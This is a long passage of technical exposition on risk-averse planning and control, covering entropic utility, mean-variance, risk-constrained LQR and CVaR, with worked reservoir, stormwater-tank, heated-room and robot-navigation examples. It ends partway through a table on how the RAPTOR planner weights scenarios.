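Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced this approach in 1972. According to Patton and colleagues, the entropic utility is the only convex or concave utility with this recursive form. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) likewise reports that entropic risk measures are the only utility-based risk measures with this kind of consistency over time.

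In the two-day example from the discussion of penalties, one plan brings either two losses of 10 points or none. Its value on the second day is −10 if the first day brought a loss and 0 if it did not. Adding the first day's reward gives −20 or 0, and the entropic utility of that gamble is −14.3 at θ = 0.1. The plan with exactly one loss is worth −10, so the planner prefers it.

The same property rules out some reasonable preferences. An owner whose savings are nearly gone after a bad month may want to be more careful the next month, but past losses cannot affect the choices of a planner with a fixed θ unless they also change the system's state.

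Variance does not separate in this way. If s₁ is the state after the first step,

Var[Z] = E[Var[Z | s₁]] + Var[E[Z | s₁]]

The second term measures how much the average return varies with the outcome of the first step. The best action after a lucky first day can therefore depend on what would have happened after an unlucky one. Suppose the planner loses either 10 points or nothing on a coin toss on the first day, and can choose to waste 5 points on the second. If the score is the mean minus 0.2 × the variance, never wasting points scores −5 − 0.2 × 25 = −10. Wasting 5 points after a lucky toss changes the possible returns to −10 and −5, which scores −7.5 − 0.2 × 6.25 = −8.75. The best plan before the toss is therefore to waste the points if the toss is lucky, but a planner that recalculates after a lucky toss gets a higher score by keeping them.

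*Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) identifies both consequences, the failure of dynamic programming and the inconsistency over time, and calls mean-variance optimisation of random systems a long-standing open problem. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that the problem is NP-hard over a finite horizon, so there is probably no efficient method that solves every case. Even deciding whether a policy with zero variance exists is NP-hard. Planners that use variance therefore usually settle for a good plan found by gradient search, as Patton and colleagues do, or change the definition of variance so they can compute it step by step.

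### Exponentials too large for a computer

The exponential that makes dynamic programming possible is awkward to compute when losses or gains are large. The 32-bit numbers common in neural networks cannot hold e⁸⁹, so at θ = 1 a run that loses 89 points causes overflow. A run that gains 105 points produces a number so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which has no logarithm.

A planner with sampled returns can subtract the largest exponent from every exponent before taking exponentials, then add it back after taking the logarithm. Patton and colleagues avoid the exponential by using the sample mean and variance. Both methods still depend on having sampled the rare bad runs, which dominate the average of exponentials.

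A learner that stores exponential values in a neural network has a harder problem, because its gradients contain exponentials too. Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, trained a network this way to balance a pole on a cart, with two risk-averse and two risk-seeking settings of θ. The estimates and gradients shrank almost to zero in the risk-averse settings and grew by orders of magnitude in the risk-seeking ones. The network learned the best policy in only one of the four settings.

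To fix this, they have the network represent the logarithm of the value. If x is the network's estimate and y its target, both as logarithms, the gradient contains the factor eˣ(eˣ − eʸ). Factoring the larger exponential out of the difference leaves a term between −1 and 1, so only the other factor can explode, and they rescale and clip it. With this change, the network learned the best policy in all four settings. They warn that the method may still be unstable elsewhere and that θ needs tuning for each task.

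A simpler test used a grid of 100 squares with a cliff. The penalty was 1 point for each move and 10 for a fall, and one move in five could go in a random direction. Risk-averse policies took a longer path away from the cliff, while risk-seeking ones followed its edge. At θ = 10 the stored values exploded even without a neural network, and the policy could no longer reach its goal.

Granados and Pacheco also tested their method on simulated robots. In one region of each course, they added random noise to the reward. The noise averaged zero, so a risk-neutral robot had no reason to avoid the region. Their risk-averse robots mostly stayed out of it and earned returns comparable to those of the best competing methods, while an earlier entropic method did worse on every task. The tests show that the method reduces variance, but because the noise harmed nothing, they don't show whether it would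 prevent collisions or falls.

### What caution costs in recent tests

*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) tests the entropic utility on tasks where the cost depends on the whole run. The planner simulates possible futures from the current state, concentrating on promising actions. In one test, an agent has to visit all parts of a grid as evenly as possible, but some squares can trap it for long periods. In another, it has to imitate the movements of an earlier agent that never got trapped. The table shows costs over 128 runs.

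| Task | Risk aversion | Mean cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even exploration | θ = 0.001 | 0.167 | 0.93 |
| Even exploration | θ = 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Imitation | Near zero | 0.106 | 0.81 |
| Imitation | θ = 500 | 0.192 | 0.44 |

In both tasks the highest cost fell by nearly half while the mean cost rose by about 80 per cent. The cautious explorer did this by staying in a corner, away from the difficult squares.

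The result was less attractive in a third task, where an agent had to bring two resources home while avoiding enemies. The more valuable resource lay close to the enemies. At θ = 8 no enemy defeated the agent, but in 82 per cent of runs it brought home either nothing or only the less valuable resource. Its median cost was about 0.87, compared with a mean of 0.16 at θ = 0.125. Whether avoiding defeat is worth this loss depends on how bad a defeat is, which the owner has to decide before choosing θ.

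These values of θ are much larger than the 0.009 for the reservoir because θ depends on the unit of the return. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, θ has to be ten times smaller to produce the same behaviour. A θ chosen for one system is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

If the planner applies the entropic utility to a discounted return, later rewards are smaller and its aversion to risk fades, so the best action in a state depends on the time step. *Recursive* entropic risk instead applies the same θ to the value of the next state at every step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much data a learner needs for this objective when it can sample from a simulator, and *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) treats learning from a fixed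 dataset. However, the recursive measure no longer describes the distribution of the total return, and Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Aware LQR with Temporally Coupled States* that such nested measures can be hard to interpret.

High risk aversion also requires a lot of data. At θ = 0.009, the exponential of a 1,000-point loss is about 8,100, so a loss that occurs once in 8,100 runs counts as much as all the runs without a loss combined. A learner with data from only a few thousand runs may have no example of one.

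### Linear systems with quadratic costs

One class of systems allows exact formulas for both the risk-neutral and a risk-averse controller. In a *linear-quadratic regulator*, or LQR, the next state is a linear function of the present state, the action and random noise, and the cost is quadratic. In one dimension, with x for the distance from a target, u for the action and w for the noise, the system is

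next x = A × x + B × u + w

and each step costs Qx² + Ru². The constants Q and R are the prices of deviation and of control effort.

Suppose the noise has a mean of zero and a variance of W, and that the expected cost of all later steps is V × (next x)² plus a constant. The expected value of this future cost is

V × (Ax + Bu)² + V × W

The noise appears only in V × W, which the action cannot change. Minimising the rest together with Ru² gives

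u = K × x, with K = −ABV/(B²V + R)

The value of V one step earlier is Q + A²V − A²B²V²/(B²V + R), which does not contain W either. The *feedback gain* K is therefore the same however large the noise is. If A, B, Q and R are all 1 and the horizon is long, the controller corrects about 62 per cent of each deviation. Making the noise variance a hundred times larger multiplies the average cost by a hundred but does not change this percentage.

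Smith and Chapman give a one-step example of what a risk-averse controller could do instead. The cost is u² + (w + u)², where u is the action and w is noise with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a third moment of −0.5, so its large values tend to be negative. The mean cost is 1 + 2u², which is lowest at u = 0. The variance of the cost is 4u² − 2u plus a constant, which is lowest at u = 0.25. A small positive action partly offsets the large negative shocks but slightly raises the mean cost. If the noise were symmetric, its third moment would be zero and the best action would be 0, however averse the controller was to variance.

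The older way to make an LQR risk-averse is to minimise the average exponential of its total cost. David Jacobson did this in 1973, and with normally distributed noise the solution is again a simple formula. With other noise the objective may not exist. For example, if the noise has an exponential tail, like the reservoir's inflow, the average exponential of a squared deviation is infinite for every θ above zero.

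### A limit on unpredictable costs

Tsiamis and colleagues keep the ordinary LQR objective and add a limit on what they call *predictive variance*. At each step the controller forecasts the next state penalty, which is Qx² in one dimension. The constraint is

E[sum over t of (state penalty at t − its forecast one step earlier)²] ≤ ε

where a smaller ε means more caution. This measures how unpredictable each step's penalty is, rather than the variance of the whole return, and the change makes the problem solvable. In one dimension with Q = 1, let m be the predicted state, δ the prediction error, W its variance and S its third moment. The difference between the penalty and its forecast is

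2mδ + δ² − W

and its expected square is

4W × m² + 4S × m + a constant

The constrained quantity is quadratic in the predicted state, so the constraint fits into the standard LQR calculation. A Lagrange multiplier μ turns the constraint into two extra terms in the cost of every step.

The first term raises the price of deviation from 1 to 1 + 4μW, so the noise now affects the gain. In the example with all constants equal to 1, a controller with μ = 0.5 corrects 79 per cent of each deviation when the noise variance is 1, and 96 per cent when it is 10. With several state variables, the price matrix becomes

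Q + 4μQWQ

which adds the most in directions that are both costly and noisy.

The second term comes from skewness and moves the target. If control effort is free, the best predicted state is

m = −2μS/(1 + 4μW)

For the flying robot, which a gust hits about once in 100 steps, W is 99 and S is 9,702. As μ grows, the best predicted state approaches −49. Since the average gust adds 1, the robot then aims for −50, the most cautious position described earlier. At μ = 0.001 it aims for about −15, so a gust takes it to 85 instead of 99, but the average squared distance rises from 99 to about 292.

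The complete controller is

action = gain × state + offset for skewness + offset for average noise

All three parts follow from formulas that the controller evaluates backwards from the last step. As μ rises, the average cost rises and the predictive variance falls, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the μ that meets the limit ε. If the risk-neutral controller already meets the limit, the best μ is zero. If ε is below the lowest achievable predictive variance, no controller meets it.

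Tsiamis and colleagues prove that the controller is stable for every μ over a long horizon, so deviations die out when there is no noise. The usual LQR conditions are enough, because the constraint only increases the penalty for deviation. The method also requires the noise to have a finite fourth moment, which is a much weaker condition than a finite average exponential.

In the main test, a robot flies over a flat surface for 5,000 steps. Wind along one axis usually has a mean force of 30, but on one step in five the mean is 80. Wind along the other axis is weak and symmetric. The controller first cancels the average wind.

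| Gain (absolute value) | Risk-neutral | Risk-constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Position, windy axis | 0.70 | 2.10 |
| Velocity, windy axis | 1.20 | 2.21 |
| Position, calm axis | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Velocity, calm axis | 1.38 | 1.51 |

The risk-neutral controller corrects position more strictly on the calm axis, because the designers penalised deviations there twice as heavily. The risk-constrained controller triples the position gain on the windy axis and raises the gain on the calm axis by only a fifth. It also keeps the robot on the side away from the large gusts. Large state penalties become much rarer, but the robot performs slightly worse in weak wind and uses more control effort.

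An exponential controller that was given only the variance of this wind also corrected deviations more strictly, but it did not compensate in advance for the direction of the gusts, and large deviations remained. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the controller's formula assumes normally distributed noise.

*Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues, 2021) makes a fairer comparison, using normally distributed wind and a robot that had only noisy measurements of its position. Because this wind is symmetric, the offset disappears and all the caution comes from the gain. The exponential controller did best at a risk parameter of about 0.006. Above that, deviations and control effort both increased, and at 0.01 both were excessive. Control theorists call the point where the exponential objective stops having a solution "neurotic breakdown". The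 risk-constrained controller with μ = 0.5 kept deviations about as small as the exponential controller did at its best, with less effort. Even at μ = 100 it remained stable and had the smallest deviations of all, though it used the most effort.

When the controller cannot observe the full state, the penalty for deviation has to account for the uncertainty of its estimates as well as the wind. Tsiamis and colleagues prove stability in this case only for normally distributed noise. They also warn that forecasting one step ahead can make the controller short-sighted. If a reservoir fills slowly over a wet month, for example, the level on any single day might differ very little from the forecast. The quadratic cost is also a problem because it penalises 10 units above the target as much as 10 units below, whereas an overflow does far more damage than a shortage.

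Wei and colleagues extended the forecast penalty to several consecutive states, so that a designer can also discourage abrupt changes, such as those in a building's temperature. They simulated a moving mass that receives a strong push in one direction on about one step in five. In their first experiment, a greater weight on predictive variance narrowed the range of outcomes but required more control effort. At the highest weight, the mass also stayed further from its target.

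A penalty on abrupt changes sometimes worked better than a penalty on variance. Wei and colleagues compared two controllers that used nearly equal effort and discouraged changes over nine past steps. After about 30 steps, the controller with no weight on variance had the narrower range of positions, while the one with some weight on variance generally had the narrower range of velocities. In a preliminary test with other settings, more weight on variance did not consistently narrow the range of positions, because the variance penalty applies to a combined cost and position is only part of it. Unlike CVaR, their measure also counts unusually low costs as risk.

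## Controlling the average of the worst outcomes

Variance counts an unusually good season as a risk. A planner can avoid this by looking only at the bad end of the distribution. Let C be a cost, such as the penalties for one day. Its *value at risk*, VaR_α(C), is the smallest number that C exceeds with probability at most α. At α = 5 per cent this is the 95 per cent quantile, so a limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint. The *conditional value at risk*, CVaR_α(C), is the average of C over the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 100 per cent it is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the highest possible cost.

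VaR depends on where the worst outcomes begin but not on how bad they get. For the reservoir with penalties of 10 points per unit of overflow and 1 point per unit of shortage, every level between 59.7 and 70.0 units has a 5 per cent VaR of zero, because no more than 5 per cent of days bring any penalty. A planner that minimised VaR would therefore rate 60 and 70 units equally, although overflow is almost three times as likely at 70.

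The VaR of a total can also exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose each of two independent reservoirs has a 4 per cent chance of losing 100 points. Each has a 5 per cent VaR of zero, but the chance of at least one loss is 7.8 per cent, so the VaR of the total is 100. The CVaR is 80 for each reservoir and 103 for the total. CVaR is *subadditive*, meaning the CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs. It is also monotonic, unlike the mean-variance objective. *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues, 2021) gives both properties as reasons for using CVaR in safety analysis.

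### The worst 5 per cent of days

To average the worst outcomes, a planner seems to need to know first which outcomes they are, and that changes with every plan. A formula that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000 removes the difficulty:

CVaR_α(C) = min over s of { s + (1/α) × E[max(C − s, 0)] }

The number s is a trial threshold. Raising it by one point adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(C > s)/α from the second. These changes cancel when P(C > s) = α, so the best threshold is the VaR. For any fixed s, the formula contains only an ordinary expectation, and the planner can search for the best threshold and actions together.

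In the reservoir, that search gives two conditions for one day's cost at α = 5 per cent:

10 × P(overflow costs more than s) = P(shortage costs more than s)

P(overflow costs more than s) + P(shortage costs more than s) = 0.05

The first is the risk-neutral balance, applied only to the worst days. Together they set the two probabilities at 0.05/11 and 0.5/11. With exponential inflow,

e^(−(100 − x + s/10)/10) = 0.05/11 and 1 − e^(−(60 − x − s)/10) = 0.5/11

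and the solution is s = 12.2 points and x = 47.3 units. At the risk-neutral level of 58.3 units the CVaR is 32.0 points, so the planner lowers it by a third. The mean cost rises from 1.7 to 6.0 points a day.

| α | Level before inflow | Overflow probability per day | Chance of an overflow in 100 days | CVaR of one day's cost | Mean cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58.3 | 1.55% | 79% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
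| 10% | 53.5 | 0.96% | 62% | 15.0 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 47.3 | 0.51% | 40% | 21.6 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 32.7 | 0.12% | 11% | 36.4 | 18.1 |

At α = 5 per cent, the reservoir still overflows in 40 per cent of 100-day runs. The planner stops at 47.3 units because, at that level, ten in every eleven of its worst days are dry, with a shortage of more than 12 units. An owner who chose CVaR out of fear of floods may not expect it to respond mostly to droughts. For any α above about 17 per cent, nothing changes, because only 17 per cent of days at 58.3 units bring a penalty. The worst fraction therefore already includes every costly day, and its average is the mean divided by α.

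A risk-neutral planner would also hold 47.3 units if the overflow penalty were about 140 points a unit. So for a single day's decision, a higher penalty could do everything CVaR does. The advantage of CVaR is that an owner can say what "the worst 5 per cent" means before seeing how the planner behaves.

### Worst days and worst seasons

An owner may care about the total for a season rather than about single days. Applying CVaR to the season's total leads to a very different level than applying it to each day. The table compares three fixed levels over 100 independent days.

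| Level | Average cost of the worst 5% of days | Average cost of the worst 5% of seasons | Average season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.3 | 32.0 | about 670 | 168 |
| 56.5 | 28.3 | about 660 | 184 |
| 47.3 | 21.6 | about 940 | 603 |

Of all fixed levels, 56.5 units gives the lowest CVaR for the season. The level that is best for the worst days makes losses in the worst seasons about 40 per cent higher than under the risk-neutral planner. Holding less water prevents some overflows, but it causes shortages worth about 550 points every season.

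The recommendations differ because very bad days rarely fall in the same season. By subadditivity, the season's CVaR at 58.3 units can be at most 100 × 32.0 = 3,200 points, but it is about 670. If storms clustered, the worst seasons would contain more of the worst days and the gap would narrow. Under the stated penalties, even an owner who cares only about the worst twentieth of seasons should lower the water by less than 2 units.

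### A plan the operator would not keep

A small example shows a further difficulty with CVaR for a whole run. A storm comes in 10 per cent of seasons and causes a loss of 100 points. Seasons without a storm cause no loss. After a storm, the operator can either release water immediately, which floods some fields and causes a certain loss of another 20 points, or keep it and face a 10 per cent chance of losing another 100. The owner wants to minimise CVaR at α = 10 per cent.

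Before the season starts, the worst 10 per cent of seasons are exactly those with a storm. Their average cost is 110 points if the operator keeps the water and 120 if the operator releases it, so the best plan is to keep it. If a storm then comes, the operator can apply the same rule to the remaining cost. The worst 10 per cent of outcomes now have an average cost of 100 points if the operator keeps the water and 20 if the operator releases it, so the best choice is to release it.

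Economists and control theorists call this kind of reversal *time inconsistency*, and it also affects the mean-variance objective. The original plan is risk-neutral after a storm because every storm season is already among the worst 10 per cent, and the objective counts only the average of those seasons. An owner who is responsible for the season's total has a reason to stick to that plan. People living below the dam, who have just been flooded, may reasonably prefer the second choice.

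Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues say the planner can respond by either committing to its original policy or treating the problem as a game against its future selves. A planner that replans every day and recalculates the worst 5 per cent of outcomes does neither, so its choices over time may not minimise the CVaR of any quantity.

### Remembering the cost so far

To compute the policy that is best from the start, a planner minimises E[max(C − s, 0)] for a fixed threshold s. The effect of another point of cost depends on how much the run has already cost, so the planner needs to know that total as well as the water level. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott therefore added the accumulated cost to the state, which lets dynamic programming solve the problem for each s while an outer search finds the best s. In the storm example, any s from 0 to 100 is optimal. After the storm, the cost has already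 reached the threshold, so each further point counts in full and the planner compares average costs.

The accumulated cost can range widely, which makes the enlarged state expensive to compute with. An alternative is to carry a risk level between 0 and 1. It relies on the fact that CVaR equals the highest mean cost that can result when the probability of each outcome may rise by a factor of up to 1/α. If Z is that factor, then for a fixed policy

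CVaR_α(C) = max over Z of E[Z × CVaR_{αZ}(C | next state)]

where Z lies between 0 and 1/α and averages 1. In the storm example Z is 10 after a storm and 0 otherwise. The risk level after a storm is therefore 10 × 10 per cent = 100 per cent, which is risk neutrality again.

In 2015 Yinlam Chow and colleagues built a dynamic programming algorithm on this decomposition. It chooses the best action for every combination of state and risk level, and other researchers adopted it widely. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the algorithm can choose the wrong policy. In one small example, it predicts a CVaR of 100 for the return of the action it chooses, but the true value is 0.

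The decomposition is correct for a fixed policy, but the error arises when the algorithm chooses the policy at the same time. The planner must commit to a policy first, and the worst weights Z for that policy then determine its CVaR. The algorithm reverses this order and lets later actions adapt to the risk level that the weights imply. This gives the planner information it will not have in practice, so the predicted result can be too good. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) traces the failure to this gap between the value that the algorithm assigns to a policy and the policy's true CVaR. The error is dangerous for safety work because the planner may underestimate the tail risk.

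The finding affects a study of water tanks and heating. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman, Lacotte and colleagues, 2019) uses the algorithm of Chow and colleagues and offers a proof that it is exact for certain linear systems. The costs must be convex and the actions must form a continuous, convex range. The argument is that the order of choosing policy and weights does not matter under these conditions. The later counterexample does not contradict this result, because it has only a few separate actions. However, the proof does not cover the water tanks in the study, which are nonlinear.

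The study's simulated costs are still valid measurements of the tank policies that the researchers tested, but those policies are not guaranteed to have the lowest possible CVaR. By 2021, Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues described the step from the decomposition to the algorithm as an open research question, and they used another method. Adding the accumulated cost to the state avoids the problem.

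### Safe starting levels

For a flood, the highest water level often matters more than the sum of all the excesses, because it determines how far the water spreads. Chapman and her co-authors therefore apply CVaR to the largest violation in a run. Let g(x_t) be the distance by which the state at time t lies outside its limits. The *risk-sensitive safe set* contains every starting state from which some policy achieves

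CVaR_α(largest g(x_t) during the run) ≤ r

A smaller α or r makes the requirement stricter and the set smaller. If g is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and α is 100 per cent, the requirement becomes a joint chance constraint with limit r.

In the single reservoir, the largest overflow in a 100-day season, averaged over the worst 5 per cent of seasons, is 44 units when the planner holds 58.3 units and 33 when it holds 47.3. The reservoir's starting level hardly matters because the operator can release any amount of water on the first day. Safe sets become informative when control is weak and a bad start is hard to correct.

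Computing a safe set exactly means handling both a maximum and a CVaR. Chapman and colleagues avoid both with an upper bound:

CVaR_α(largest g) ≤ (1/γ) × log( (1/α) × E[sum over t of e^(γ × g(x_t))] )

The bound combines three inequalities. First, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, divided by γ, is at least the maximum and exceeds it by at most log(T + 1)/γ for a run with T + 1 states. Second, the CVaR of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the CVaR. Third, the CVaR of a positive quantity is at most its mean divided by α, which follows from setting s = 0 in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

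The remaining expression is the average of a sum of daily terms, so ordinary dynamic programming can minimise it without an enlarged state. In effect, the planner is risk-neutral with an exponential penalty. Because α only divides the expectation, one calculation gives a single policy and a bound for every α. A smaller α therefore makes the safety test stricter without making the policy more cautious. The method also requires bounded violations. With the reservoir's exponential inflow, the bound would be infinite for any γ of 0.1 or more, as it was for steep exponential penalties.

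In a test on two stormwater tanks with γ = 22, the approximate set contained 66 to 84 per cent of the starting states that were safe in simulation under the same policy. A better policy might make more states safe, so the set's share of all the states that can be made safe could be lower. The right γ depended on the starting state, α and the shape of the disturbances, and the researchers chose it by inspecting the results.

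In *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021) solve the problem exactly in principle by adding the largest violation so far to the state. As with accumulated cost, the planner then repeats the calculation for many values of s. The drawback of this method is the computing time it needs.

| Method | Addition to the state | Computing time for two tanks |
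|---|---|---|
| Algorithm of Chow and colleagues, as used in 2019 | Risk level | About 230 hours on 4 cores |
| Upper bound with exponentials | None | About 10 minutes per design on a laptop |
| Exact method | Largest violation so far | About 54 hours on 30 cores for four designs |

The times come from different tank models and run lengths, so they give only orders of magnitude. But the computation for two tanks already needs a cluster, and each further tank would multiply the number of states.

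### A valve too weak to help

The stormwater system in these studies has two tanks that fill with runoff during a storm. A valve connects them, and water flows through it by gravity from the higher level to the lower. The second tank has a drain. The controller can only set how far the valve opens.

In the 2019 study, a storm lasts four hours, and each run is scored by the sum of the overflow depths, in feet, over 48 five-minute intervals. Moving from nearly risk-neutral control (α = 99 per cent) to the most cautious setting (α = 1 per cent) reduced the CVaR of the worst 1 per cent of runs by only about 0.02. The corresponding VaR also fell by about 0.02, the mean by 0.01 and the variance by 0.004.

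Chapman and colleagues attribute this to the valve's limited power, and the system's dimensions support their explanation. Runoff into each tank averages about 12 cubic feet a second. Before the first tank overflows, even a fully open valve can drain no more than about 4.4 cubic feet a second from it. Over four hours, average runoff adds about 176,000 cubic feet. The tank holds 99,000, and the valve could remove at most 64,000 in that time. The tank must overflow whatever the controller does, so the choice of objective can't make much difference.

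Changes to the equipment had much larger effects. Chapman, Fauß and Smith compared a baseline design with three alternatives in a one-hour storm. They counted the starting levels from which the CVaR of the highest overflow could stay within 1 foot. The table shows how much this safe set grew relative to the baseline.

| Change to the design | α = 99% | α = 5% | α = 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump in place of the valve | 93% | 210% | 900% |
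| Second tank 20% larger in area | 34% | 71% | 330% |
| Extra storm drain for the first tank | 8% | 7% | 5% |

The pump can move 10 cubic feet a second in either direction, whichever level is higher. Its advantage grows as α shrinks, partly because the baseline's safe set becomes small, so any gain is proportionally large. The quick upper bound overstated the pump's benefit, giving a gain of 360 per cent instead of 210 at α = 5 per cent, but it ranked the three changes in the same order. Chapman and colleagues recommend the bound for screening many designs before an exact analysis of a few.

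These percentages measure safe starting levels, and the reductions of 0.02 measure overflow, so they are not directly comparable. Still, an operator whose reservoir keeps flooding should check whether the outlet can release enough water before using 230 hours of computing on a more cautious objective.

### CVaR and exponential costs in a heated room

The 2019 study also compares CVaR with *exponential disutility*, which is the entropic utility with its sign reversed so that lower is better. In the main test, a controller adjusts a room's heating every five minutes to keep the temperature between 20 and 21°C for an hour. The room cools by about 0.17°C per interval with the heating off and warms by about 0.24°C at full power. Random disturbances tend to push the temperature up.

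The researchers ran each policy a million times. When the room started at 20.1°C, the CVaR policies had clearly lower costs in the worst 1 per cent of runs than the exponential ones. When it started at 20.5°C, neither type of policy could do much about high temperatures, because the controller could only stop heating and wait.

At the middle setting of risk aversion, the CVaR policy also had the lower variance, although the exponential objective is meant to reduce variance. The paper compares α = 5 per cent with a risk parameter equivalent to θ = 0.475 in the form of entropic utility used here, but these settings are not necessarily equally cautious. The most cautious exponential policy had a θ of only 0.495. Since θ depends on the unit of cost, a higher value might have closed the gap.

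CVaR kept its advantage when the researchers changed the distribution of the disturbances after computing the policies. They recommend it when costs are skewed towards bad outcomes, the owner cares about those outcomes, and the controller has enough power to affect them. Otherwise they prefer the exponential objective because it is simpler and faster to compute. CVaR's α is also easier to interpret than θ, which is a more secure advantage than the measured one.

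### CVaR as a constraint

An owner can also keep expected return as the objective and put a limit on CVaR. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, do this for a whole family of risk measures. For a cost C, an *optimised certainty equivalent* has the form

min over t of { t + E[g(C − t)] }

where g is a function that sets how heavily costs above and below t count. Several objectives from this field are special cases:

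- g(u) = max(u, 0)/α gives CVaR, with t in the role of s.
- g(u) = (e^(θu) − 1)/θ gives the exponential disutility.
- g(u) = u + (θ/2)u² gives the mean plus θ/2 times the variance.

With the last choice, g slopes downwards wherever u is below −1/θ. Lowering a cost in that range raises g, so the mean-variance objective can reject a change that lowers some costs and raises none. With the first two choices, g never slopes downwards.

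Lee and colleagues apply the measure to the costs of single time steps, pooled over the whole run and all possible runs, with later steps counting for less. Their CVaR is therefore the average cost of the worst fraction of steps, like the daily CVaR of the reservoir. For a fixed t, each step's reward r becomes

t − max(t − r, 0)/α

and the problem is an ordinary one with a changed reward, so it needs no accumulated cost in the state. The weakness is also that of the daily CVaR, since the measure takes no account of whether the bad steps all fall in the same run.

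Their algorithm extends the ordinary Lagrangian method by updating t as well as the multipliers after each round of policy improvement with PPO, a standard learning method. Each update moves t towards the cutoff where the worst fraction of outcomes begins. Lee and colleagues prove that this Lagrangian version has the same optimal value as the constrained problem if, for every t in some region around the best one, a policy exists that meets all limits with some margin. In practice nobody knows that region in advance, and without the condition the solution is only approximate.

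The experiments tested the method on four navigation tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmarks, with random noise added to the robot's actions. The table compares its results with those of unconstrained PPO, averaged over the last ten runs.

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, CVaR limit | Return, PPO | Return, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
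| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

A cost of zero is far better than anything Tetteh and Fleming achieved with standard methods on similar tasks. The robot kept over half of its return on the goal task but lost nearly 90 per cent on the button task. Ten runs are too few to show that violations have stopped, because a robot that violated a limit in one run out of four would still have ten clean runs in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Tetteh and Fleming used 100 runs for each policy.

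The navigation results are also weak evidence for CVaR in particular. These tasks assign a cost of 1 to a violation and 0 to a safe step. The CVaR of such a cost is the probability of a violation divided by α, as long as that probability is below α. Limiting the CVaR is therefore the same as setting a stricter limit on the average cost, which an ordinary constraint could do.

Speed limits are a better test, because speed is continuous and its worst values can differ greatly from its average. In the speed-limit tasks, Lee and colleagues found that t settled at the matching upper quantile of the robot's speed, as the theory predicts. The robots also moved more cautiously than they did without the constraint. Training took 5 to 18 million steps across all the tasks, and the step sizes for t and the multipliers needed tuning.

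## A planner tested on reservoirs, heated rooms and navigation

Lee and colleagues' robots learned by trial and error over millions of steps. A planner that already has a model of its system can instead calculate how each action changes the return and use that to improve its plan. RAPTOR, short for "Risk-Aware Planning using PyTorch" (a software library for neural networks), does this for the entropic utility, the mean-variance objective and CVaR. It first appeared in a short workshop paper, *End-to-End Risk-Aware Planning by Gradient Descent* (Patton, Jeong and colleagues, 2021), followed by a longer preprint the same year and the final version in 2022 (Patton and colleagues). The method is essentially the same in all three, but the settings and some of the results differ.

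### From random inflows to a gradient

A planner can improve a plan by *gradient ascent*. It computes the *gradient*, which is how much its objective would change if each action were slightly larger, and then moves each action a small step in the direction that increases the objective. Randomness makes the gradient harder to compute. If a simulator draws tomorrow's water level from a distribution that depends on today's release, it returns only a number, with no formula that connects that number to the release.

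RAPTOR draws the random part first. It writes every transition as

next state = φ(state, action, ξ)

where φ is a fixed formula and ξ is a random draw that does not depend on the state or the action. The reservoir equation already has this form, with the inflow as ξ. For a robot that lands at a normally distributed distance from where it aimed, the formula is position + move + σ × ξ, with ξ from the standard normal distribution. Once the planner has fixed a scenario, the whole run is ordinary arithmetic. The planner then repeats four steps:

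1. Draw N scenarios.
2. Simulate the current plan in each of them, which gives the returns v₁ to v_N.
3. Estimate the chosen risk measure from these returns.
4. Work backwards through the calculation to find the effect of each action on the estimate, and adjust the actions.

The four-day storm in the single-reservoir example illustrates the last step. The fixed plan released 10 units every day, and the level was above 100 at the end of days 3 and 4, with a penalty of 4 points for each unit above 100 on each day. Releasing one more unit on day 1, 2 or 3 would have lowered both levels and reduced the penalty by 8 points. Releasing one more on day 4 would have lowered only that day's level and reduced the penalty by 4 points. The gradient for this scenario is therefore 8, 8, 8 and 4.

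### How each risk measure weights the scenarios

In a dry scenario, the same calculation favours releasing less water. The planner has to combine these conflicting gradients, and it does so with a weighted sum:

gradient of the objective = w₁ × (gradient of v₁) + … + w_N × (gradient of v_N)

The choice of risk measure affects only the weights. With v̄ for the average return, they are:

- for the mean, 1/N for every scenario;
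- for the entropic utility, a share proportional to e^(−θvᵢ), which grows quickly as the return falls;
- for the mean-variance objective, (1 − θ(vᵢ − v̄))/N;
- for CVaR, 1/(αN) for the worst αN scenarios and zero for the others.

The table applies these weights to four scenarios for one fixed plan, with θ = 0.1 and α = 25 per cent. The third column shows how releasing one more unit on day 1 changes the return.

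| Scenario | Return | Effect of one more unit | Mean | Entropic | Mean-variance | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0 | 25% | 1.7% | −7.5% | 0% |
| Dry | −2 | −1 | 25% | 2.1% | −2.5% | 0% |
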